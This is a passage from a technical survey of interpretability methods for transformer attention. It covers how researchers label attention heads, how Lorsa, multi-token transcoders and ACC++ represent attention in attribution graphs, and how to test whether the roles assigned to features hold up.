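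The label predicts that removing the head will make illegal placements more likely, but only in its own region. To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced a head's output at the marker with its average over 1,280 puzzles. The average keeps whatever the head writes on every board and removes what depends on the digits of this one. They measured the mean change in the logits of illegal placements,

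$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{ablated}} - \ell_{\text{clean}}\right]$$

first in the head's own region and then in a control region of the same kind that the head doesn't specialise in.

| Head | Its region | Change in its region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | 1.426 | −0.170 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | 1.690 | −0.216 |
| L6H3 | Box 5 | 0.937 | −0.108 |

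Removing L4H6 raises the logit of an illegal placement in columns 4 to 6 by 1.426 on average. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so this multiplies the odds of that placement, relative to one whose logit did not change, by $e^{1.426}$, or about 4.2. In the control region, the logit of an illegal placement changes by −0.170, which multiplies the odds by about 0.84. So removing the head does not make the model worse at following the rules everywhere, as general damage might.

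Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report how ablation affected legal placements in the same region. If it raised every logit in columns 4 to 6, illegal placements would show the same increase. The direct reading makes this unlikely, since the head promotes missing digits, but reporting both figures would settle the question. They also don't report whether the model made more illegal moves. If an illegal placement starts with a tiny probability, making it four times as likely may not change the model's moves.

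The features the heads rely on are only partly known. Simple classifiers applied to the middle layers identified without error which digits each row, column and box contained, but they identified the digit in a single cell at most 80% of the time. The residual stream is therefore organised by region, which is consistent with the heads' label. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they did not fully explain how the heads come to attend to their regions.

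The suppression is also useful later in the model. In the last MLP, 91 neurons each detect when a particular cell has only one candidate left, and raise the logits of all nine placements for that cell. Just before this MLP, the right digit already had the highest logit of the nine in 98.77% of such cases.

The head's role is unusually clear in this example, probably because the model processes only Sudoku. A label that holds over many puzzles comes close to describing everything the head does, although the ablations cover only the marker, not the later steps of the solution. In a language model, a head found on one task may do something else on most inputs.

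### Rhymes and line widths

HeadVis is meant for checking the role assigned to an attention head. It shows the texts where the head attends most strongly, computes scores, such as an induction score, over ordinary text, and runs QK and OV attributions on any pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The rhyme-matching head, which attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", was found in a search for induction heads. Luger and colleagues score each head by averaging its attention over the cases in ordinary text where an induction head would copy after an exact repeat. High-scoring heads in early layers mostly copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. The rhyme head also does some ordinary induction, such as after a repeated "I'm". Other heads matched opposites, kinship terms, words across languages, or the first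 items of two lists.

The label "induction head" is correct but incomplete for these heads. The score counts only identical tokens, so it misses looser matches. One needs the QK features to find out what kind of similarity a head responds to.

Testing on a wider range of text did more to undermine the label of an early-layer head that researchers first studied for its role in line breaking. The head attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the current line. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1".

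To check whether these behaviours also differ inside the head, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which each set varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. Luger and colleagues treat the PCA results as hypotheses, because high-variance directions may not affect the attention score. A stronger test, which no one has yet done for this head, would split it into three smaller heads and check whether together they reproduce the original.

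Even the label for the years is wrong at the edge of the range, because of the 1986 cutoff described in the previous section. No one has explained the cutoff, and because the test used one fixed sentence, it is unclear whether the cutoff would be the same in other contexts. Luger and colleagues found it only because there are few enough years to test them all.

### Selecting answers and finding the odd one out

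The answer-selecting head in Haiku got its label from multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the option marked as correct. The texts that activate it most include a sentiment classification function and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. PCA didn't help this time, because the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

The attributions suggested a common pattern. The key-side features represented content that the model had marked as relevant, and the query-side features represented being about to produce such content. The OV circuit then copied the content. But the features differed across settings. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

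To test whether this is one behaviour or several that look alike, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that the same weights mapped to a similar direction. The closest ones also represented some kind of relevant content, although they were nearly orthogonal to one another in the residual stream. The head apparently treats these features as versions of the same thing. When they repeated the test with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

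Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selecting head has a single role, picking out what is about to be mentioned again. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and can't state the behaviour precisely enough to test it. The description "relevant content" could fit almost any token that a head might usefully copy.

The narrow label, "attends to the correct answer", was an easy mistake to make because every multiple-choice question has a correct option. On such questions, the broader label, "attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant", predicts the same behavior. More questions of the same kind would not have separated the two labels, even with careful ablations.

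The last head seemed at first to link places with people and teams. In one text it attended to Jason Kidd, a basketball player, from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is best known as a Net. Luger and colleagues then tried sentences of their own, in which the head seemed to attend to the odd one out. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who did play for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

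This was tested on 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, when one is not. Of the five cities, the foreign one received the most attention from the country's name 98% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Luger and colleagues compared the head's query for each country with its keys for various cities, after subtracting the averages. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's weights apply, the similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17. The weights therefore reverse the relation, and the head attends to the foreign city because they suppress attention to the country's own cities.

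The pattern is much harder to find on ordinary text. Some examples have nothing to do with places, and in others all the places are from the same region. In one example that seemed to make no sense, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at "a", and the odd-one-out head responded to those features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the label is right.

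The median for 51 other African countries was only 0.27. All of them also differ from Zambia, so that difference can't explain why Ivory Coast got three times as much attention as a typical replacement. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places. The 98% figure is good evidence for that part, but little evidence of how much of the head's behaviour it covers.

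### Heads with several roles

In 2024, researchers examined the ten SAE features that each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads seemed most responsible for. Only 14 heads had ten features that were all clearly related, so the researchers estimated that over 90% of the heads did at least two different things. One head in layer 10 had features for copying numbers and for completing web addresses, and ablating it hurt both tasks much more than ablating other heads in that layer did.

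That estimate depends on how broadly one defines a role. The researchers counted one head as having several roles because its features promoted words from unrelated contexts, but noted that it could also be a general "context" head. A head could also have more roles than they counted, since ten features may be too few to reveal the less common ones.

Later work has mostly added examples rather than a new count. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) modified heads to put 0.99 of their attention on a chosen token, then checked whether translations improved. Some heads helped with several relations between words, in a few cases across different language pairs and grammatical problems. The paper suggests that these heads' outputs share some component, so they may resemble the answer-selecting head more than the line-width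 head.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) label parts of a head separately in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They take the singular vectors of the QK and OV matrices in Llama 3.2-1B, find text on which each one is most active, and have a language model describe it. In head 25 of layer 11, one pair of QK vectors connects words about festivals on the query side with months, holidays and seasonal events on the key side. When a text mentions Halloween and later "pumpkin", the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another pair in the same head responds to phrases like "from [place]" on the query side and to abbreviations such as "Inc" and "NY" on the key side.

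Cho and colleagues scored each description by testing whether it could predict which texts activate the vector. The festival descriptions scored 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random prediction. But they warn that this kind of automatic description can also produce plausible results for random directions. The change in attention is therefore better evidence than the scores. Many vectors in the model scored zero, which could mean that they have no clear role or that the example texts don't reveal it.

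### Whether a head is the right unit

Pruning studies provide part of the case for treating heads as units. Tan and colleagues cite earlier findings that most heads can be removed with almost no loss of quality, and that a small number account for most of the performance on many tasks. These findings show that some heads matter far more than others, but not that each important head does only one thing.

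Luger and colleagues expect the natural units to look roughly like attention heads but not to coincide with the model's actual heads. Part of their argument is that a head's output can vary along many directions, while an MLP neuron can write along only one. If a neuron does two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write line widths along one direction and years along another, and later layers can read each separately. A head can therefore have several roles without any superposition.

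Conversely, one behaviour may be spread across several heads, so that studying each head alone would reveal only fragments of it. Luger and colleagues suspect that this occurs, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

Units smaller than a head can also be too small to capture a role. If the answer-selecting head does only one thing, it does so by matching many different kinds of mark, which may take up a large share of the head's dimensions. Splitting the head into single directions would then turn one role into dozens of narrow ones. It therefore seems safer to assign a role to a behaviour in a head, stating what the head attends to and what it then writes, than to the head itself. The Sudoku heads may each have only one role, but that conclusion came from checking them.

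### Rules instead of descriptions

Luger and colleagues couldn't validate their label for the answer-selecting head because it was too vague to be falsified. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by replacing descriptions with explicit rules. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, so each label applies to a feature of a head's output. They took the features of the head's input from an existing SAE.

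Two numbers connect an output feature to the inputs. The attention score of a query-side feature *q* and a key-side feature *k* is their interaction weight from QK attribution, without the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The value score measures how much *k* promotes the output feature if the head attends to it. For an output feature with encoder direction *u* and a key-side feature with direction $d_k$,

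$$\text{value score}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

where $W_V$ maps the residual stream to the head's smaller space. When both scores are positive, they give a rule of the form "*k*, then later *q*, activates the output feature". One first-layer feature, for instance, is active when a text contains "If" followed later by "then".

For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 key features with the highest value scores, pair each with the 100 query features that have the highest attention scores, and rank the resulting 10,000 rules. They then predict that the feature is active whenever any of the top rules matches. With about 100 rules, this worked well for most features. It worked less well in later layers, which also needed more rules.

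The test was fairly easy, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. It compared the texts that activate a feature most strongly with random texts that don't activate it at all. A random text is seldom a near miss, so an overly broad rule can still score well. For the line-width head, a rule like "a '1' followed by three digits" would do well on this test, even though it fails from 1987 onwards.

Rules can, however, capture exceptions that example texts don't show. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, and its main rule is "://" followed by "com". The word "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is slightly negative (−0.007 against 0.119). When "twitter" is in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing itself, so the feature weakens. The feature's role is therefore closer to "the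 end of a web address, unless the text mentions Twitter". The top examples would include only addresses without "twitter", so someone reading them would have no reason to add the exception.

Friedman and colleagues call these absence rules. They found a possible distractor like "twitter" for most of the features they checked, and more often in later layers. For the first layer, they give the share as over a quarter in one part of the paper and over a third in another. The distractor appeared in only 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a feature's main rule. When they added distracting words to the start of texts that activate first-layer features, the activation fell further with each copy. The method is unusual in using the weights to find competition for attention, so no one has to guess which other position mattered.

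They also found a few features that depend on counts. One is more active when "games" occurs several times, which no rule about a single pair of tokens can capture.

These rules are precise enough to test, but they don't fully describe a role. They assume that one pair of features decides where the head attends, and that the head copies the content of the same feature that attracts its attention. Neither is always true, since a head can attend by position and copy meaning. The rules also cover only what activates an output feature, and Friedman and colleagues have no formal description of what the feature does afterwards. A list of 100 rules is also hard to use as a label. Someone still has to notice that "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", each followed by words like "sober" or "cruise", belong to one feature about cars, and that summary needs a separate test.

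## Putting attention and MLP features in one graph

In a transcoder graph, an annotator can label the "Texas" features at the token "Dallas", but not the step that moves this information to the end of the sentence, because attention appears only in the edges. Whole heads would be awkward nodes because one head can do several unrelated things, so most attempts to add attention to the graph look for smaller units.

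### Features for what attention writes

The oldest option is to train an SAE on the output of an attention layer, which researchers began doing in 2024. That output is a sum over heads and over the positions they attend to. Apart from a constant, the input to each SAE feature therefore splits in the same way:

$$f_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{h} w_{enc}^\top\, o^{h}_{ij}$$

where $o^{h}_{ij}$ is what head *h* carries from position *j* to position *i*, and $w_{enc}$ is the direction the feature responds to. The sum shows which head and which earlier token activated the feature on a given prompt.

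In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added these features to graphs made with cross-layer transcoders. The new nodes place each movement of information at one layer and one position. The researchers found them less helpful than expected, because they often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. For example, if one Texas feature is active at "Dallas" and another at "is", a node for Texas arriving at "is" adds little. Such a node also has no fixed set of heads, since different heads can activate it on different prompts.

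Jermyn and colleagues preferred multi-token transcoders, which learn what moves and how it moves together. Each feature has an encoder that reads one position, a decoder that writes at another, and a set of weights that mixes the attention patterns of the layer's real heads. The activation that arrives at position *i* is

$$z^f_i = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \lambda^f_0\, \delta_{ij} + \sum_h \lambda^f_h A^h_{ij} \Big)\, a^f_j$$

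where $a^f_j$ is the activation of feature *f* at the source, $\lambda^f_h$ is the weight it gives to head *h*, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise. The $\lambda^f_0$ term lets a feature stay where it is, as an MLP feature would. In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 4 at "Sally" and gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two heads. If those heads attend to "Sally" with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the feature arrives with an activation of (0.4 + 0.2) × 4 = 2.4.

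Many of the 100,000 features on an 18-layer model had clean attention patterns. One feature attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical mixing weights.

Jermyn and colleagues used the same method to test attention superposition, the hypothesis that a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads, much as it spreads a concept over several neurons. They trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. In a separate experiment, they trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers together. It needed about half as many active features as two SAEs trained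 on one layer each. A node confined to one head or one layer may therefore represent only part of a behaviour.

Neither kind of feature can show why the model attended to a position, because both take the attention patterns from the original heads as given. Both also add reconstruction error, which builds up from layer to layer. Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream instead for this reason.

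### Many small heads

The imitation needs its own queries and keys to explain the attention pattern as well. Jermyn and colleagues tried this earlier by training a wide attention layer to copy the original layer, with a penalty for complicated heads. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the results were still messy, which the researchers blamed on the training setup.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a similar idea to work. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each one reads a single direction and writes a single direction, so its activation is one number per position:

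$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(w^h_v \cdot x_j\big)$$

Here $w^h_v$ is the direction the head reads, $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and $A^h_{ij}$ is an attention weight that Lorsa computes from its own queries and keys. At each position, only the *K* heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between their combined output and the original layer's output.

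The terms of the sum form the head's *z* pattern. Each term is the head's attention to a token multiplied by the value its reading direction gives there. Suppose a Lorsa head at the final "is" of the Dallas prompt gives 0.6 of its attention to "Dallas", 0.3 to "capital" and 0.1 to the other tokens. If its reading direction gives 5 at "Dallas", 0.5 at "capital" and 0 elsewhere, the terms are 3.0 for "Dallas" and 0.15 for "capital". About 95% of the activation comes from "Dallas", although "capital" gets half as much attention as "Dallas" does. A plot of attention alone would make "capital" look much more important than it is.

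He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, using 800 million tokens for each.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

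The third row is a compromise. He and colleagues wanted queries and keys to be as simple as the outputs, but performance dropped when they gave them fewer dimensions. They kept the original dimension and saved parameters by making groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one set of query and key weights. Jermyn and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from matches between single query directions and single key directions. They could not get close to the original patterns with a reasonable number of matches. Determining where a head attends apparently takes more dimensions than representing the output of one unit.

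Lorsa heads are often much more specific than ordinary attention heads. One in Pythia is an induction head only for the word "you". It attends to earlier places where "you" followed the current token. In the original model, two heads in the same layer share this function almost equally. He et al. estimate that about a quarter of Lorsa heads correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads.

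When Llama is given "36+62=", six Lorsa heads bring the two numbers to the last position, three for each number. For 36, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. These heads show how the numbers reach the position where the model adds them, which MLP groupings don't cover.

He and colleagues also compared Lorsa with SAEs on attention outputs by having a language model describe units and scoring the descriptions. In 24 comparisons on Pythia, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Since Lorsa units are no easier to describe than SAE features, the main case for Lorsa is that its units have attention patterns that one can trace.

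The grouping problem returns because the units are so narrow. The published examples include separate induction heads for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Jermyn and colleagues clustered multi-token features by their mixing weights and found groups of every size, with no natural division between attention behaviours that move one direction and those that move many. Lorsa permits only one direction per head, so it splits a broad copying behaviour across many heads, which an annotator then has to regroup. Lorsa heads that share queries and keys are an obvious place to start, although He and colleagues found some such groups with no clear connection in meaning.

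Lorsa has other weaknesses as part of a graph. Most of its heads were inactive. Its errors correlate in size and direction with those of SAEs trained on the same layers, so changing the type of dictionary may not remove the error that accumulates across layers. He and colleagues also looked for Lorsa heads that help determine where a later head attends, as previous-token heads do for induction heads, but their early attempts failed. A graph with frozen attention leaves out connections of this kind.

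### Complete Replacement Models

In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which also developed Lorsa, combined the two kinds of dictionary. Its software library for this work, *Llamascopium*, lists the result as Complete Replacement Models, which use transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for the attention layers. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could generate graphs with both attention and MLP features for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

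The released dictionaries are labeled "16k - k64" on Neuronpedia, meaning about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer with 64 active per token. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the model as having 28 layers, so each token has up to 1,792 active attention units, and a ten-token prompt has up to 17,920 before pruning, in addition to the MLP features. Including attention nodes makes the graph more informative but increases the need for pruning and grouping.

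In the graphs described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, triangles represent Lorsa heads and circles represent transcoder features. Selecting a triangle shows the texts that most activate the head, with a *z* pattern for each. A separate panel lists the query-side and key-side features, singly and in pairs, that best explain why the head attends from one position to another. The panel uses essentially the same QK attribution that Kamath and colleagues applied to ordinary heads.

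Neuronpedia uses the Dallas question as its demonstration. In the older graph, Texas features at "Dallas" connect directly to features for capitals at "is". With attention nodes, that edge can become a chain with a Lorsa head in the middle:

| Question about the Dallas prompt | MLP features only | With Lorsa nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Which information reaches "is"? | Visible from the features at both ends | Visible, and the carrying unit can have its own label |
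| In which layer does it move? | Hidden in a sum over many routes | Given by the node's layer |
| Which token does it come from? | Given by the position of the source feature | Given by the node's *z* pattern |
| Why does the model attend there? | Missing | Listed as query and key features |

In the invented case above, the unit at "is" might attend to "Dallas" because a query-side feature for questions about capitals matches a key-side feature for place names. An attention node also keeps the movement visible when an annotator groups all the Texas features into one supernode, as long as the Lorsa head isn't in that group.

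Neuronpedia's announcements give no reconstruction error, completeness score or replacement score for these graphs, and they don't describe any steering of Lorsa nodes. They establish what the graphs can display, but claiming that Qwen3-1.7B moves information about Texas this way would require interventions like those Hanna and colleagues made on the MLP features.

### A chess model with both kinds of feature

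The best available evidence on combining Lorsa with transcoders comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which decomposes Leela Chess Zero. This model plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. Its input has 64 tokens, one for each square of the board.

Three chess players rated the features from 1 to 5 on how consistent their activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. The Lorsa score may be too low because the raters did not see the *z* patterns, which show the square the information came from.

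Chess also allows stricter checks than most text does, because a program can determine whether a description is true of a position. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each feature they selected. One Lorsa feature is meant to mark squares that the player's own bishop can reach. When it was active, the rule held 98.7% of the time, and it was active in 85.8% of the cases where the rule held. Another seems to mark squares of the same colour as the one under the player's king. Its rule held every time the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 8.6% of the cases where the rule held. Lin and colleagues attribute such low figures to feature splitting, in which several features share one concept, so a true description of one feature can be too broad.

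They connected the features in a different way from an ordinary attribution graph. They subtracted one feature's contribution from the residual stream, let the rest of the original model run normally, and measured how much each later feature changed:

$$\text{effect of } i \text{ on } j = \frac{a_j^{\text{steered}} - a_j}{a_j}$$

If a later feature's activation falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the effect is −0.25. Attention isn't frozen during the second run, so the measurement includes any change in where later heads attend. But effects measured this way overlap and, unlike the edges of a frozen graph, don't add up to the activation. The method also needs a separate run for each feature.

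Lin and colleagues' main case is a position where White can deliver checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The model gave another move 35.8% and the checkmate only 28.8%. In the pathways, attention carried information about the bishop on d3, which supports the queen. The pathways also included the black rook's defence of the pawn. Lin and colleagues trace the model's preference to features that overestimate a threat connected with the pawn on g2. They support these findings with interventions, but present the overestimated threat only as a possible explanation for the model's blind spots.

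Chess has a fixed set of squares and exact rules, so these results may overstate how well the method works in general. But they show that Lorsa features can be part of circuits that affect the original model.

### Fine-tuning attention until it is sparse

Draye and colleagues instead use the gated fine-tuning described earlier to make the model's attention simple enough that ordinary heads can serve as units. A gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. During training, the pressure to close gates eases automatically whenever the prediction loss exceeds its limit.

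To see how this affects feature graphs, they trained cross-layer transcoders on both the original GPT-2 and the sparse, fine-tuned version. In ten pruned graphs, they measured how much each edge depended on each component by blocking all paths through that component and comparing what remained with the full edge. Accounting for 90% of an edge's attribution took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. The time to analyse a graph fell from several hours to several minutes, because closed gates have no influence and can be skipped.

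On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the output "small". In the original GPT-2, more than forty heads were needed to reach that share. All five heads read from the same position and wrote directly to the last position. Draye and colleagues then traced which features influenced the relevant queries and keys. The queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large".

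They describe this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a few heads also carry the edge and "opposite" features affect their attention. But the "opposite" features were on the query side in Haiku and are on the key side in the sparse GPT-2. The two models may find antonyms differently, or fine-tuning may have changed how GPT-2 does it. Analyzing the five heads' counterparts in the original GPT-2 would help to separate these explanations.

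The simplification varies a lot between tasks. Across the tasks tested in GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, circuits with sparse attention needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The feature-level analysis left out OLMo-7B because training cross-layer transcoders for it was too expensive. Sparse attention therefore makes the graph easier to read but doesn't make the MLP dictionary less expensive to train.

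### Tracing signals between the model's own components

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ACC++ to trace which earlier components made a head attend to a particular token. ACC++ starts from the singular vectors of each head's QK matrix, which earlier work by some of the same researchers had found to align with features. It needs neither a dictionary nor any further training.

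ACC++ splits the output $o_m$ of each earlier component along the query-side singular vectors $u_k$ of the head. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and its contribution to the attention score of position *j* is

$$c_j = \big(u_k u_k^\top o_m\big)^\top\, W_{QK}\, x_j$$

The contributions of all the candidates add up exactly to the head's scores before the softmax. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 144 earlier sources and 64 directions, which gives roughly 9,200 candidates on the query side alone. ACC++ treats the key side the same way, using the other set of singular vectors.

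ACC++ then accounts for the softmax by using integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. It removes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recomputes the weight each time. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold and keeps the removed candidates as the explanation. Each recalculation covers the whole row of scores, so a signal counts only if it raises the chosen position's score relative to the others.

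This addresses the problem of competing positions more directly than QK attribution does. ACC++ also removes the complication with rotary encodings by applying the rotation to the token vectors first, so one matrix per head works at every distance.

To build a graph, Franco and colleagues start from the components that affect the answer's logit directly and explain where each head attended. They repeat this for the heads that sent the signals, until no attention remains to explain. All of this uses the activations from one ordinary run of the model. The graphs are much smaller than those of the earlier version of the method, which used a linear approximation in place of the softmax. These are the averages for the indirect-object task:

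| Model | Nodes, earlier version | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, earlier version | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

The reduction means that most of what the earlier version included was unnecessary for the attention it was supposed to explain. When Franco and colleagues removed subsets of the remaining signals, task performance often changed, although the residual stream hardly did (the cosine similarity before and after removal was close to 0.99).

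Most signals use a single direction, which makes them candidates for a label. Franco and colleagues collected the texts where each signal was strongest, had a language model describe the signal, and tested whether a judge model accepted the description more often on those texts than on random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. They acknowledge that this is a low bar, because a description only has to do better than chance. The judge's typical accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 for the three models, compared with 0.76 for SAE features in earlier work. The largest model has the lowest scores, which is discouraging for using the method on much larger models.

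Labelling the signals can still reveal things that labelling the heads would miss. The indirect-object circuits clustered by the order of the names in GPT-2 and by smaller changes in wording in Pythia. The heads received different signals in different clusters, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in several languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but often with language-specific signals. A head can therefore keep the label "Name Mover" across prompts while the reason it attends to the right name changes.

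They also traced the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B, with an automatic description on each edge. The nodes in the graph are whole heads and whole MLP layers. An MLP layer appears as the source of a signal, but ACC++ explains only how components direct attention, so it can't show which features inside the layer produced "Texas" or what activated them. A transcoder graph explains what the MLPs compute from the information they receive.

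### Original, imitation or retrained model

These methods also differ in which model their explanations are about.

| Method | Source of the attention patterns | Model that the explanation describes |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on attention outputs | The original heads | The original patterns, with imitated outputs |
| Multi-token transcoders | Mixtures of the original heads | The original patterns, with imitated outputs |
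| Lorsa and Complete Replacement Models | New queries and keys | An imitation |
| The chess pathways | The original model, during each steered run | Imitated features, tested in the original |
| Sparse fine-tuning | The fine-tuned heads | A retrained model |
| ACC++ | The original heads | The original |

Lorsa has its own queries and keys, and He and colleagues found that they are not just copies of the original ones. So, strictly, an explanation of why a Lorsa head attends to "Dallas" applies only to the replacement. The original heads could produce the same output by attending for other reasons, and training on outputs alone would not reveal the difference.

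Transcoders already have a milder version of this problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that connections calculated from a transcoder's weights are properties of the transcoder. They hold for the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the real MLP, and the standard derivation does not bound how much the approximation error can distort them. Approximating attention as well adds another source of error.

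Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest judging such substitutes on two separate measures. Reconstruction is how well each imitated layer matches the real one, and replacement is how well the whole substitute model predicts the same tokens when it runs by itself. They count an attribution graph's replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. Only replacement tests show whether errors stay small when every layer depends on the imitations before it. These tests would be more informative for Complete Replacement Models, which have no original MLP or attention layers left to correct the errors.

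Sparse fine-tuning avoids imitating attention, but Draye and colleagues' feature graphs still use transcoders for the MLPs, so they describe an imitation of a retrained model, two steps away from the original GPT-2. The fine-tuning also trained the model to match the original's output probabilities, which helps preserve the original's behaviour but not the internal computation that produces it. If a developer deployed the sparse model itself, the difference from the original GPT-2 would not matter, because the model under study would be the one in use.

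OpenAI trained a model for Python code with sparse weights from the start. Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for the model's MLPs, but Lin, Chanin and Hanna warn that the viewer is not yet fully validated. Explanations of this model describe it directly, but they are little help in understanding how an ordinary model handles the same code.

ACC++ has the strongest claim to describe the original model, but its labels may still be wrong, and in Gemma most of its signals have no description that beats chance on its own test. The Dallas question would be a good case for comparing ACC++ with a Complete Replacement Model, but the published ACC++ graph is for Gemma-2-2B and the other is for Qwen3-1.7B. Running both methods on Qwen would let researchers check whether the Lorsa heads that carry "Texas" correspond to real heads in the ACC++ trace, and whether the same information determines where they attend.

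## Testing whether the assigned roles are right

Someone who labels a group of features "Texas" may be claiming up to four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | On the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes the members | Use the label to guess which texts activate them, including near misses | They respond to "Houston" but not to "Tulsa" |
| The group affects the output | Remove it | "Austin" becomes less likely |
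| It affects the output in the way the label implies | Change it, and look for a result that other labels would not lead one to expect | Putting California features in its place produces "Sacramento" |
| The role holds on other inputs | Repeat the change on new prompts | The swap also works in a question about the governor of Texas |

An accurate description of a group doesn't show that the model uses it. Patel and colleagues' "plus sign" groups were coherent but didn't explain how the model adds. Birardi and Paulo cite a more worrying result from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs can get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on a trained transformer and on one with random weights. A random transformer can't answer the Dallas question, so none of its features has a role in answering it. Its features can still get good descriptions, presumably because different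 words produce different activations even when the weights are random. A high score is therefore not evidence that a feature does anything, though descriptions of trained models may still be accurate.

An effect on the output doesn't show that the label is right either, because removing enough components of any kind damages a model. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps, random features usually made the original answer disappear. Intervening on a "Texas" group could also lower the probability of "Austin" even if the label were wrong, for example because the group's features prompt the model to name some capital. Birardi and Paulo therefore claim only the lower two of Geiger and colleagues' (2025) three levels of interpretive claims for their groups, and they don't claim to have identified the variables the model computes with.

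A role that passes tests on one type of prompt may not hold on others. The answer-selecting head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to the correct option on multiple-choice questions, but the texts on which it is most active include no such questions.

Failed tests are ambiguous too. Removing a correctly labelled group may change very little if other components compensate for it.

### A test protocol

A test of all four claims could go as follows.

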